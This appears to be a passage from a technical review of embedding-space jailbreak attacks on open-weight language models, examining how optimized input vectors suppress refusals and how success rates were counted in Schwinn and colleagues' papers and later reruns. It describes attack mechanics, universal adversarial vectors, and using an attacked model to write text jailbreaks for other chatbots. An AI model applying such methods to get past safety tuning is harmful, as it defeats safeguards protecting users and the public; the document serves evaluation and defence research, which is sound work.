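Models trained with circuit breaking were an exception. The original test of that defence started from a row of "x" characters. With this start, the models wrote the target correctly and then continued with more "x" characters. Schwinn and Geisler replaced the row with a few sentences of ordinary English that told the model to follow instructions and claimed a research purpose. This was the first replacement they tried, and they did not tune it further. The conference version of *Soft Prompt Threats* uses the same sentences for these models and reports that they improved the generated text.

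The two findings are compatible. The preprint measured whether the attack succeeded on models without this defence, where the starting point hardly mattered. On the defended models, the starting point affected the part of the response after the opening, which the loss does not cover. The original tokens can still influence the response, perhaps because the vectors have not moved far from them.

### Why the search is easy

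Each input vector of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers, so an attacker using twenty adversarial vectors can adjust 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. One backward pass computes the exact gradient of the loss with respect to all of them.

An attacker searching for a text suffix of twenty tokens has fewer choices and gets less guidance from the gradient. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to try. Xhonneux and colleagues describe choosing the best suffix as a combinatorial problem with exponentially many solutions. Even an attacker who changes one token at a time has about 640,000 possible changes at any point (20 positions × 31,999 other tokens). GCG can use the gradient only to shortlist these changes, because a gradient is exact only for very small movements and replacing one token with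 another is a large jump.

The vectors also hold far more information than tokens. Choosing one of 32,000 tokens takes about 15 bits, so a twenty-token suffix holds about 300 bits. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits per number, hold about 1.3 million bits. Easley and Farquhar make the same point when they explain why their attack is stronger than PEZ, which also runs gradient descent on vectors but replaces each one with the nearest real token at the start of every forward pass. They vary their attack's strength by changing the share of each vector's numbers that the attacker controls, from all of them down to one in 32. The smallest share would still leave 128 numbers to adjust in a vector of 4,096.

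Small changes to so many numbers can add up to a large drop in the loss. If the 81,920 slopes have an average size of 0.01, a signed step of 0.001 lowers the loss by about 81,920 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.82. In the previous section's example, the loss on "Sure, here" had to fall from 2.51 to 0.17, which would take three such steps if the slopes stayed the same. The slopes change as the vectors move, so the estimate holds only for small steps. In the first toy step, the same calculation predicts a fall of 0.2 × (0.91 + 2.73) = 0.73, but the loss fell by only 0.36 because the step was so large.

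Twenty vectors can represent any twenty-token text, since the attacker could set each vector to a row of the embedding table. The lowest loss that vectors can reach is therefore at least as low as the lowest loss for any text of the same length. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it, because the search can get stuck in a local minimum. Local minima do not seem to have been much of an obstacle on the chat models that Schwinn and colleagues attacked, where the attack took an average of nine iterations.

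### How far the vectors move

The step size and number of iterations limit how far each vector can move, although the attack sets no explicit limit. With a step of 0.001, no number in a vector can move more than 0.009 in nine iterations. If all 4,096 numbers moved that far, which would require every slope to keep the same sign throughout, the vector would end up √4,096 × 0.009 = 64 × 0.009 ≈ 0.58 from its starting point. If the signs changed at random between iterations, the distance would be about 0.19.

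If a typical embedding vector in Llama 2 has a length of roughly 1, nine iterations could move the adversarial vector by at most 58% of that length, or by about 19% if the signs were random. Two unrelated vectors of length 1 are roughly at right angles, which puts them about 1.4 apart, so nine iterations would take the vector less than half of the way from an exclamation mark to an unrelated word. These changes are still large compared with what researchers allow when they restrict the attack. For Llama 2, Xhonneux and colleagues limit the change in each vector to 5% of the average length. A single signed step of 0.001 on all 4,096 numbers would move the vector by 0.064, which already exceeds that limit. They use a step of 0.0001 for this model.

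Two measurements on other models suggest how far apart real tokens are. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the distance between two token vectors as the largest difference in any single number. Among all 30,522 token vectors of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, the closest two are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. A move of 0.009 in every number is less than a third of the smallest gap. Easley and Farquhar sampled distances between token vectors in Google's Gemma 2 9B and found that only 1% were below 0.025. Embedding tables differ in scale, so neither result carries over directly to Llama 2, and a step of 0.001 may be cautious for one model and large for another.

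This spacing may help explain why replacing the optimized vectors with their nearest tokens destroyed the attack. A vector that has moved less than half the distance to the closest neighbouring token is still nearest to its starting token, so replacing it would bring back the exclamation mark.

Each number in a prompt vector can move by up to 0.2 in 200 iterations, and by up to 2 in the 2,000 iterations that Schwinn and colleagues used against models with circuit breaking. Stopping as soon as the target appears avoids most of this movement. If an attacker continues the run to collect more answers, those answers come from vectors that may be well outside the range of any real token.

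## Attacks on one request at a time: what success was measured

In a per-prompt attack, the attacker optimizes a fresh set of adversarial vectors for each request. Schwinn and colleagues reported results for this version three times: in October 2023, in a February 2024 preprint, and in the 2024 conference paper that grew out of the preprint. All three contain success rates at or near 100%, but the experiments differed in almost everything that affects such a rate:

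| | October 2023 | February 2024 preprint | 2024 conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Llama 2-Chat 7B, Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B, LlamaGuard 7B | Llama 2-Chat 7B, Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B, two models with circuit breaking; Llama 3 70B in a separate test |
| Requests | AdvBench behaviours | AdvBench behaviours | HarmBench standard behaviours |
| What counted as success | The model wrote the target opening | An answer that passed as harmful, apparently under a keyword rule | An answer that HarmBench's judge model labelled harmful |
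| Checks per request | None after the opening | 1 or 20 | 20 |
| Reported rate | 100% | 53.8% to 100% | 100% |

### Three ways to count

The attacker can pause the search at any iteration and have the model answer using the current vectors. A run of 200 iterations could therefore produce 200 different answers to the same request, and the success rate depends on which answers the researchers count.

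The first-response success rate counts only the answer at the first iteration that triggers the target opening. The last-iteration success rate counts only the answer from the vectors left at the end. The cumulative success rate takes answers at many points in the run and counts the request as a success if at least one of them is harmful. Write hᵢₖ for the judge's verdict on request i at check k, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. With n requests and K checks, the cumulative rate is

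C = (1/n) × Σᵢ max(hᵢ₁, …, hᵢK)

To see how far the three rates can diverge, return to the chat model that refuses to discuss soup. An attacker asks for four recipes, runs fifty iterations on each, and has the model answer at every tenth. Suppose the target opening first appears at iteration 10 in all four cases:

| Request | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leek soup | recipe | recipe | recipe | recipe | recipe |
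| Onion soup | no | no | recipe | recipe | recipe |
| Tomato soup | no | recipe | no | no | no |
| Pumpkin soup | no | no | no | no | no |

The first-response rate is 25%, the last-iteration rate is 50% and the cumulative rate is 75%, all from the same twenty answers. Nine of them (45%) contain a recipe.

Schwinn and colleagues introduced the cumulative rate mainly for testing unlearned models. They argued that a model that has supposedly forgotten something should not reveal it even after many attempts, and they extended the argument to harmful answers. The cumulative rate suits an attacker who runs the model at home, since nothing limits the number of tries. However, the attacker also has to recognize the good answer among the bad ones. In an experiment the judge does this, but someone who wants instructions they don't already understand may not be able to. For that person, the first-response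 rate is closer to what the attack delivers.

### October 2023: the opening alone

In the first experiment, Schwinn and colleagues attacked only the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, using AdvBench's harmful behaviours. They reported a "trigger response rate" of 100%, meaning that the model produced the affirmative target for every request. They gave no rate for harmful answers because nobody judged the text after the target.

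The paper prints five sample outputs, one of which breaks down into repetition. The attacks that produced them ran for 500 steps, although producing the opening took only 8.8 steps on average. Because the samples were hand-picked, they can show that full harmful answers occur but can't be used to estimate how often.

The preprint's results on the same model and list suggest how large the difference is. At the first iteration that triggered the opening, Llama 2-Chat gave an answer that counted as harmful for 53.8% to 68.5% of requests, depending on the number of vectors. So roughly a third to a half of the agreeing openings apparently did not lead to such an answer. The comparison with the 2023 attack is loose, because that attack could alter the request itself, whereas the 2024 attack appended new vectors.

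### February 2024: four models and three sizes of attack

For the preprint, the researchers attacked four models on AdvBench with one, five and twenty adversarial vectors. Each run lasted 200 iterations. At every tenth iteration the model wrote 100 tokens after the target, which gave twenty checks per request. These are the per-prompt results:

| Model | Rate | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
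|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | First response | 53.8% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| | Cumulative | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Vicuna | First response | 93.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| | Cumulative | 99.4% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Mistral | First response | 93.1% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| | Cumulative | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| LlamaGuard | First response | 94.6% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| | Cumulative | 100% | 100% | 100% |

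The choice of success rate makes much difference only for Llama 2-Chat. With twenty vectors, the attack succeeded at the first response on 68.5% of requests and at a later check on the other 31.5%, about 164 requests. The number of vectors also matters only for this model, because the other three were already above 93% at the first response with a single vector.

The preprint states in its text that per-prompt attacks reach a cumulative success rate of 100% on every model except Vicuna. This is correct at each model's best setting, but the table shows that attacks on Llama 2-Chat, the only well-defended model in the set, reach 100% only with twenty vectors. With one vector, 55 of the 520 requests never produced an answer that counted as a success, and with five vectors, 17 did not.

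The preprint compares these figures with the success rates that Zou and colleagues reported for GCG, which were 99.0% on Vicuna and 56.0% on Llama 2-Chat. The embedding attack's 100% on Llama 2-Chat is nearly double GCG's rate, but it allows more than one try per request. With only one try, the embedding attack's rates on that model are 53.8%, 58.8% and 68.5%, so the single-vector attack is slightly below GCG and the twenty-vector attack is about 12 points above. Twenty vectors is the closer match in length, because GCG usually uses a suffix of twenty tokens. The comparison is still rough, since the GCG figures come from another paper's experiments and the researchers did not rerun GCG on the same requests with the same twenty checks.

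The preprint reports last-iteration rates for universal attacks, where one set of vectors serves many requests, but not for per-prompt attacks. In the universal attacks, the final iteration was less successful than earlier ones. On Llama 2-Chat, a single universal vector had a cumulative rate of 99.6% and a last-iteration rate of 79.4%. It is therefore unclear how often a per-prompt attacker would succeed by running the search to the end and using the final vectors.

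### What twenty checks add

Repeated checks can make a weak attack look nearly perfect, so a cumulative success rate is hard to interpret without the number of checks. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of producing a harmful answer at each check, and the checks are independent. Over twenty checks, the cumulative rate, meaning the chance of at least one harmful answer, is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 98.8%. It would be about 67% with five checks and practically 100% with a hundred.

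Real checks are not independent, so the cumulative rate usually rises more slowly than this. All twenty checks concern the same request, and they will all tend to fail if safety tuning is especially strong on its topic or the model knows nothing about it. Neighbouring checks also use nearly the same input, because ten signed steps of 0.001 can move each number in a vector by at most 0.01.

In a second toy case, half the requests succeed 40% of the time at each check and the other half never succeed. The average chance per check is again 20%, but the cumulative rate after twenty checks is 50%, and more checks cannot raise it above that.

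Two results in the preprint look like this case. The first is for Llama 2-Chat with one vector, where 55 requests failed all twenty checks. If every request had the first-response chance of 53.8% at each check, and the checks were independent, the expected number of such failures would be far below one, so some requests were much harder than others.

The other result comes from the model trained to forget Harry Potter. As a baseline, the researchers randomly sampled 100 answers to each question without attacking the model. On average, 3.6% of the samples were correct. If each sample had an independent 3.6% chance of being correct, about 97% of questions would have received at least one correct answer, but the measured cumulative rate was 27.8%. The model evidently answered some questions correctly fairly often and got most of them wrong in all 100 samples.

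This baseline also shows that two methods can have similar cumulative rates despite a real difference between them. In the same experiment, once the opening had appeared, answers under the embedding attack were correct 9.7% of the time, nearly three times as often as random samples. Yet the cumulative rates were so close that the preprint called sampling "nearly as effective".

Checking more answers per request gives the attack more chances to succeed, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless answers as harmful. If all twenty answers to a request are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 33% chance of at least one false success. The same judge tends to repeat its errors on similar answers, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but it always raises the cumulative success rate. A single check is subject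 only to the judge's ordinary error rate.

### The conference version: HarmBench and a judge model

For the conference paper, Schwinn and colleagues replaced AdvBench with HarmBench's standard behaviours and scored answers with the judge model that Mazeika and colleagues released with that benchmark. They kept the twenty evenly spaced checks. The main figure shows a cumulative success rate of 100% on all five models: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2-Chat, and versions of Mistral and Llama 3 hardened with circuit breaking. The paper also reports, in one sentence, that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct succeeded every time.

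If an attack succeeds on all 200 requests, the true failure rate on similar requests is unlikely to exceed about 1.5%, so chance plays little part in this result. The larger uncertainty is how success was counted. The preprint reported a gap of more than 30 percentage points between first-response and cumulative success on Llama 2-Chat. The conference paper doesn't report first-response or last-iteration rates for its per-prompt attacks, so readers can't tell whether that gap shrank or grew on HarmBench.

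Answers were also short, at 100 tokens after the opening (roughly 75 English words), so the judge often saw only the start of a reply. The judge could accept an answer that would have trailed off a few lines later, or reject one that had not yet reached its main content.

The same figure compares the attack with four methods that produce text: GCG; AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts through repeated selection and mutation; PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request; and an "adaptive" attack that starts from a hand-written template for each model. On Llama 2-Chat, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR scored between 0.5% and 34.5%. The adaptive attack reached 100% on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 2-Chat. The researchers could not run it on the two hardened models because its inventors had not published templates for them.

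On ordinary safety-tuned models, the embedding attack had the same success rate as the best text attack, but it was faster and did not need a template. Its advantage over the other three text attacks was large but hard to interpret, because an attack that gets twenty chances per request has an edge over one that gets a single chance. The paper describes the twenty checks in its account of the embedding attack, and for the text attacks it refers to the settings in the original publications.

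### Keyword lists and judge models

When researchers switched from AdvBench to HarmBench, they also changed how they decided whether an answer was harmful. For GCG, Zou and colleagues had used a keyword rule that counts any answer as a success unless it contains a phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". A judge model instead reads the answer and decides whether it provides what was requested. The preprint criticizes the keyword rule for producing both false positives and false negatives, but its own results strongly suggest that it used the rule to calculate its success rates.

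Almost every attack on Mistral failed on the same twelve AdvBench requests. Eleven concern illegal drugs, and the twelfth concerns lowering one's taxes legally. All twelve contain the string "legal". A keyword list containing that string would reject any answer that repeated the wording of the request, however helpful the answer was. The twelve are not obviously the most dangerous requests in AdvBench, and the Mistral model had no safety tuning that would single them out.

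The numbers also fit this explanation. Twelve failures in 520 requests give a success rate of 97.7%, which recurs in the preprint's results for Mistral. With twenty chances, a per-prompt attack would sometimes produce an answer that happened to avoid the word, and its success rate did reach 100%. If this explanation is right, the failures were scoring errors, and the keyword rule slightly understated the attack's success on this model.

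The rule can also overstate an attack, by a much wider margin. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, reran the appended-vector attack of Schwinn and colleagues on four models and scored each final answer in two ways. One was the keyword rule. The other used two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted an answer as harmful only if both agreed. The requests were AdvBench's 520 behaviours and 320 text behaviours from HarmBench:

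| Model | AdvBench, keywords | AdvBench, judges | HarmBench, keywords | HarmBench, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 69.8% | 46.2% | 80.0% | 33.4% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 40.6% | 49.2% | 66.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.8% | 18.3% | 47.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.7% | 18.1% | 92.2% | 16.9% |

The gap is largest for Llama 3.2. On AdvBench, 430 of its answers contained no listed refusal phrase, but the judges agreed on harm in only 94 cases, so at least 78% of the keyword successes were not harmful by the stricter standard. Li and colleagues show what such answers can look like with examples from their own attack on this model. The model opens by agreeing, then writes numbered chapter headings and never fills them in. This counts as a success under the keyword rule because the text contains no refusal.

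For Llama 2-Chat on AdvBench, by contrast, the judges counted 256 harmful answers and the keyword rule counted only 211 successes, so at least 45 harmful answers must have contained a phrase from the refusal list. A model that adds a warning about the law and then complies would produce this pattern.

The two-judge rule is conservative because it counts an answer as safe when the judges disagree, which they did on 12% of all the answers in the study. If either judge's verdict were enough, success rates would be about 12 points higher on average across all attacks and models. That would narrow the gap for Llama 3.2 but still leave a large one.

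### One check or twenty, on the same model

Li and colleagues reported success rates for Llama 2-Chat of 49.2% on AdvBench, where the preprint reported up to 100%, and 39.4% on HarmBench, where the conference version reported 100%. Most of the difference may come from how each paper counted successes. Li and colleagues scored one final answer per request. The preprint's closest equivalent is its first-response rate, which ranges from 53.8% to 68.5% on the same AdvBench list. Li and colleagues' 49.2% is in line with that range, given their stricter judge.

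Other differences probably add to the gap. Li and colleagues drew each answer by random sampling, so a request might fail on one draw and succeed on the next. Their HarmBench set includes types of request beyond the 200 standard ones. They were also testing their own attack, and researchers have less reason to find the best settings for a competitor's. This weaker incentive cannot explain the whole gap, because the competitor's attack showed much of its expected strength on Llama 2-Chat and fell short mainly on the newer models.

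The evidence from both groups therefore suggests that a single attempt against Llama 2-Chat succeeds roughly 40% to 70% of the time. Repeated attempts on the same request raise the success rate to between 89% and 100%, depending on the number of vectors, and this higher range is the one usually quoted.

### Which of the tested models refused in the first place

A high success rate is informative only if the model would have refused without the attack, and several of the models on which attacks almost always succeeded had little or no safety tuning.

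- The Mistral model in the preprint is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that no one had trained to refuse. The conference version's list of models gives the same release. Even the instruction-tuned version would be a weak test: Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, found that Mistral-7B-Instruct gave at least one unsafe answer to 99% of JailbreakBench requests in twenty tries without any attack.
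- LlamaGuard is a classifier. Meta built it to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe, so its normal output is a label. An attack that gets it to write something else has changed its behaviour, but has not removed a refusal. The conference version leaves it out.
- Vicuna is a chat model, but a lightly defended one. GCG had already reached 99.0% on it. The preprint also compared the toxicity of Vicuna's answers with and without the embedding attack and found no significant difference, whereas the same test on Llama 2-Chat found a very large one.

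Llama 2-Chat is the only model in the preprint with both a chat format and extensive safety tuning, and the attack was weakest on it. The conference version improves the selection of models by adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the two hardened models. The paper lists the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 among its models, but the main figure shows only the hardened version.

The claim of near-total success on safety-tuned models thus rests on results for Llama 2-Chat and the hardened models, plus one sentence about Llama 3 70B, all under the cumulative count. With success counted that way, the claim is probably true. Citing the full list of models to support it would be a mistake, because three of the preprint's four models add almost no evidence.

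### Newer, larger and reasoning models

Results on models from 2024 and 2025 are lower and vary more. In Li and colleagues' rerun, the attack got a harmful final answer on 18.3% of AdvBench requests from Qwen3 4B and 18.1% from Llama 3.2 3B. Both rates are less than half its rate on Llama 2-Chat. Dubey and colleagues' rerun sampled twenty answers per request and averaged 81.0% over six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

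The low figures for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 probably mean that the original attack is poorly suited to these models, not that newer models are harder to attack through their input vectors. Li and colleagues' own attack, Prompt Embedding Optimization, succeeded about as often on these two models as on older ones. It also runs gradient descent on input vectors, but it changes the vectors of the request's own words and penalizes large changes. On AdvBench, with the same two judges and one scored answer per request, it succeeded on 72.7% of requests against Qwen3 and 75.6% against Llama 3.2, compared with 78.7% against the older Vicuna and 71.7% against Llama 2-Chat.

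Part of the advantage comes from extra attempts. When an answer contains a refusal phrase, the attack starts again from the original request with a longer target, for up to four passes. After the first pass, its keyword success rate on AdvBench was below that of the appended vectors on three of the four models. On Llama 2-Chat, for example, it was 21.7% against 40.6%, and the later passes raised it to 59.6%. The final score uses one answer per request, but that answer may come from the fourth pass. The effect resembles that of the cumulative count, except that a crude keyword test, rather than the final judges, determines when the attack stops.

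The experiment also gives evidence on whether altering the request's own vectors ruins the answer, a question the 2024 papers left open. Li and colleagues report that the altered vectors stayed so close to the originals that looking up each one's nearest token returned the original text exactly, and that most answers stayed on topic. Their attack differs from the appended version in its optimizer, targets and number of passes as well as in the placement of the changes, so comparing the success rates does not isolate the effect of placement.

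The choice of requests still affects measured success on newer models. On HarmBench, Prompt Embedding Optimization succeeded on only 37.5% to 50.0% of requests. About 36% of HarmBench requests failed on all four models, compared with under 5% of AdvBench requests. If the 2024 conference paper had used the broader HarmBench set instead of the 200 standard behaviours, its figures might also have been lower.

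Model size is the least explored variable. Apart from Llama 3 70B, every model in these per-prompt tests has 9 billion parameters or fewer. Each gradient step takes more compute on a larger model, which may be why academic groups keep to small ones. In principle, a larger model should be no harder to attack, because its input vectors have more numbers to adjust and the gradient is just as exact. The single result at 70 billion parameters supports that reasoning, but it does not show whether the reasoning holds for open-weight models many times larger.

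None of these papers reports testing the embedding attack on a dedicated reasoning model, which writes out a long working before it answers. The nearest evidence comes from text-based attacks. *Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement* (2026) tests these on six models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a reasoning model's output. Against this model, GCG succeeded on fewer than half of the JailbreakBench requests, while the paper's own method succeeded on 80%. These results show that a model of this kind can be jailbroken, but they don't establish how well optimized embeddings would work against it.

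The standard affirmative target may suit reasoning models badly. If the attack makes the model's first words "Sure, here is", those words begin its reasoning, and the model has hundreds of tokens in which to reconsider before it answers. A judge would also have to decide whether harmful material in the reasoning counts when the final answer is a refusal. The success rate would depend on that decision as well as on the number of checks.

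## One set of vectors for many requests

A per-prompt attacker must run a new search for every request. In a universal attack, the attacker optimizes one set of adversarial vectors over many requests, then appends the same vectors to new requests without optimizing again. GCG has a universal version that does this with a text suffix.

### The loss, averaged over requests

Schwinn and colleagues define both attacks as minimization problems. In the notation of the update rule, with eᵢ for the vectors of request i and yᵢ for its target opening, they are:

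Per-prompt: minimize L(F(eᵢ ∥ vᵢ), yᵢ) over vᵢ

Universal: minimize (1/N) × Σᵢ L(F(eᵢ ∥ v), yᵢ) over v

| | Per-prompt attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial vectors | vᵢ, a separate set for each request | v, one set for all N requests |
| Request | One | N, each in its own run of the model |
| Target | The opening for that request | N openings, one for each request |
| Loss | The loss on one target | The mean of N losses |
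| Slope for each number | From one request | The mean of N slopes |
| Use afterwards | The same request | Any request |

The preprint writes the target without an index, as if all requests shared one target opening. The 2024 conference version adds the index, which fits AdvBench better because most of its target openings repeat the subject of the request.

When the slopes are averaged, requests with steeper slopes have more influence on each step. Suppose the slopes for one number are +0.9 on a leek soup request, −0.2 on onion soup and −0.4 on tomato soup. The mean is +0.1, so the signed update lowers the number, although raising it would help with two of the three requests. The slopes shrink as the target becomes likely, so the requests that the model still refuses largely determine the direction.

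### What the vectors have to learn

Suppose again that the model can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry", and that the attacker appends one vector with two numbers, a and b. This time the score for request i is

sᵢ = 10a + 10cᵢb − 2

The number a has the same effect on every request. The effect of b depends on cᵢ, which is 1 for leek soup, −1 for onion soup and −0.5 for tomato soup. Both numbers start at 0, where "Sure" has a 12% chance on every request, and the step size is 0.1. After two steps, the chances of "Sure" are:

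| Attack | Vector | Leek | Onion | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt, on leek | (0.2, 0.2) | 88% | 12% | 27% |
| Universal, on leek and onion | (0.2, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The per-prompt attack raises both a and b, because both help with leek soup, but the vector it finds has no effect on onion soup. In the universal attack, the two slopes for b cancel, so only a changes. Progress is slower, but the vector works equally well on tomato soup, which was not used in the optimization. Two more steps would bring all three requests to 88%.

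In a real model, vectors optimized for a single prompt can encode the subject of the target response, for example by pushing the model towards the word "leek" whatever the request says. Vectors shared across many requests can't do this, because each target names a different subject. They have to make the model likely to agree and leave it to take the subject from the request. This is possible only if the model's refusals of different requests have something in common.

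There is good evidence that refusals of different requests have much in common. Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat nearly always refuses with one of two stock phrases. Dubey and colleagues' comparison includes two attacks that alter the model's internals. NeuroStrike switches off a set of neurons associated with refusal, and RefusalCones removes a refusal-related direction from the vectors that pass between layers. Without any attack, Llama 3.1 8B gave an unsafe answer to 8% of JailbreakBench requests in twenty tries. The rate was 87% with NeuroStrike and 92% with RefusalCones. If so few changes inside the model can disable most refusals, a fixed addition to the input could plausibly have a similar effect.

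An attacker can also find a partly universal input by accident. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) studies suffixes that GCG produced for Gemma 2 on 300 AdvBench requests, one request at a time, using harmful instructions from a set of 741. The suffixes varied widely in how many other requests they worked on. Averaging the loss over many requests makes the search less likely to settle on an input that works for only one.

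### The preprint's test on unseen requests

To test generalization, Schwinn and colleagues optimized vectors on part of AdvBench and evaluated them on the rest. One split had 260 requests for optimization and 260 for testing, and the other had 130 and 390. They tried one, five and twenty vectors, with the same models, iterations and checks as in the per-prompt tests.

The cumulative success rate on unseen requests was between 97.7% and 100% in all 24 combinations of model, split and number of vectors. The last-iteration rate was often much lower. This table gives it for the two models on which it varied most. The rows marked "520" come from a separate experiment in which the researchers optimized and tested on the same requests:

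| Model | Requests used to optimize | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 520 (same for testing) | 79.4% | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| | 260 | 90.8% | 67.3% | 79.6% |
| | 130 | 89.7% | 89.0% | 66.9% |
| Vicuna | 520 (same for testing) | 85.4% | 87.1% | 71.2% |
| | 260 | 93.8% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| | 130 | 83.8% | 85.9% | 85.1% |

On LlamaGuard and Mistral, the last-iteration rate stayed between 95.6% and 98.2% throughout. Neither model is a strong test, because Mistral was a base model and LlamaGuard was a classifier.

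The cumulative rate means something different here than in a per-prompt attack. The vectors change between checks, so twenty checks test twenty different sets, and a request counts as a success if any of them works. A cumulative rate of 99% therefore doesn't mean that one set works on 99% of requests. The last-iteration rate does describe a single set, but probably not the best one, because the researchers found that earlier iterations did better. An attacker could hold out a few requests, test every saved set on them and use the best one. On Llama 2-Chat with one vector and 260 optimization requests, the best set would score between 90.8% and 99.2%.

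Some of the remaining failures may be scoring errors. With the even split, the cumulative rate on Mistral was 98.1% for every number of vectors, or 5 failures in 260 requests. These are probably the requests containing "legal" that the keyword rule seems to have rejected. Vicuna's rate was also 98.1% in all three cases, so its failures may be the same five requests.

A larger uncertainty is whether the model wrote the target text or the program supplied it. According to the preprint, the researchers generated 100 tokens "following the instruction, adversarial embedding, and target of the attack". This could mean that the model wrote the target and then 100 more tokens. If the program supplied the target, the test measured whether the model continues after an agreeing opening, and the vectors did not have to produce that opening on unseen requests. Part of the success could then come from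 the opening alone, since supplying the start of an answer was often enough to jailbreak a model in Qi and colleagues' prefilling test. The preprint gives no success rate for the target text without the vectors, which would show how much this matters.

### Signs of overfitting

These results suggest that the attack can overfit, because later iterations do worse than earlier ones and performance sometimes improves with fewer optimization requests or fewer vectors.

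The decline in later iterations is the best supported. The researchers state it themselves, and the preprint's comparison with fine-tuning gives a 93.6% success rate after 90 iterations for vectors optimized on 130 requests. After 200 iterations, the rates for that split were 89.7%, 89.0% and 66.9%, so the attack probably got worse in between. The signed update is a likely reason because it keeps moving the vectors by the full step size after most requests produce their targets.

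A likely explanation for this decline is that the search became too specialized in producing the opening, at the expense of the answer that follows. A failure to generalize isn't the main cause, because the vector also failed on requests it had been optimized for. When the researchers optimized and tested one vector on the same 520 requests, the last-iteration rate on Llama 2-Chat was 79.4%, lower than the 90.8% on unseen requests in the even split.

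The results with twenty vectors on Llama 2-Chat look more like overfitting. The last-iteration rate was 95.6% on the requests used for optimization, but on unseen requests it was 79.6% after optimizing on 260 requests and 66.9% after optimizing on 130. There was no such drop with one vector. Twenty vectors give the attacker enough adjustable numbers to fit a small set of requests in ways that don't carry over to others.

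The claim that less data can help rests mostly on the cumulative rate, which Schwinn and colleagues found was higher on Llama 2-Chat and LlamaGuard when they optimized on 130 requests instead of 260. With five vectors on Llama 2-Chat, it rose from 98.8% to 100%. Easier test requests can't explain this increase, because the larger test set contains the smaller one. The attack must have succeeded on the three requests that had failed before, but three requests are little evidence of a trend. Halving the data lowered the last-iteration rate in four of the table's six comparisons and raised it in two. The preprint gives one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs.

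The researchers suggest that less data helped because it meant fewer optimization steps, which would fit the decline in later iterations. However, the universal objective averages over all N requests before each update, so the number of updates would be the same for any N. The explanation works only if the program split the requests into batches and updated the vectors after each one. With batches of ten, for example, a pass through 260 requests would make 26 updates and a pass through 130 would make 13. The preprint lists 200 iterations for all these experiments but no batch size. It also doesn't report a test that ran both splits for the same number of updates, which would settle the question.

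In the tests on the model trained to forget Harry Potter, by contrast, sharing vectors reduced overfitting. Universal vectors recovered 30.9% of the answers with one or five vectors and 25.5% with twenty, five to nine points more than per-prompt vectors. The researchers see the shared vectors as a form of regularization, a restriction that keeps the search from fitting the target too closely. On unseen questions, the best result was 28.6%, with one vector optimized on a quarter of the questions. Optimizing on half of them gave 17.9%. With only 55 questions in total, these rates correspond to about 12 correct answers out of 42 and 5 out of 28.

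### The conference version

In the conference paper, Schwinn and colleagues optimized on the first half of HarmBench's standard behaviours and tested on the second half. The success rate was 91.6% on Llama 2-Chat and, for the models with circuit breaking, 97.5% on Mistral and 96.25% on Llama 3. These results are more informative than the preprint's because a judge model determined success instead of keyword matching, and because they include models that had withstood most text attacks.

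The counting method is less clear. The paper uses the cumulative rate unless it states otherwise, but it calls these figures only the attack success rate. If the test set was half of the 200 behaviours, one verdict on each of the 100 requests would give a whole-number percentage, not 91.6% or 96.25%. Either the rates average several checks, or the test set had a different size.

The conference paper omits the last-iteration rates, the suggestion about optimization steps, and the comparison of different numbers of vectors on unseen harmful requests. An appendix still mentions that fewer training samples improved results on the harmful requests, although the paper no longer contains those results. Someone who read only the published version would therefore not learn that the final vectors failed on a third of unseen requests in one setting.

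It also adds two uses of universal vectors. In the first, the researchers optimized vectors on half of the HarmBench behaviours, then asked the attacked Llama 2-Chat to write 200 text jailbreaks for each behaviour in the other half. These succeeded 43.6% of the time, though that rate is less impressive if one success in 200 attempts was enough. Without the vectors, the model generally declined to write any. The text can be pasted into other chatbots, which gets around the main limit on embedding attacks. In the second, the researchers optimized vectors to make Llama 3 8B continue sentences from the first Harry Potter book. On 100 unseen sentences, the word overlap with the real continuation rose from 0.11 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shared vectors can therefore act as a general instruction, such as "continue from memory", as well as make a model agree to harmful requests.

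### Universal attacks in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work on universal attacks aims to produce text, often with similar methods. *LARGO* (2025) optimizes one shared sequence of vectors on batches of ten requests, using the same averaged loss. After each round, the attack translates the vectors into ordinary language, tests the text on separate requests and continues from there. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) follows GCG's usual design, optimizing a text suffix on 25 AdvBench requests and testing it on the next 100, but places the suffix at the start of the model's turn.

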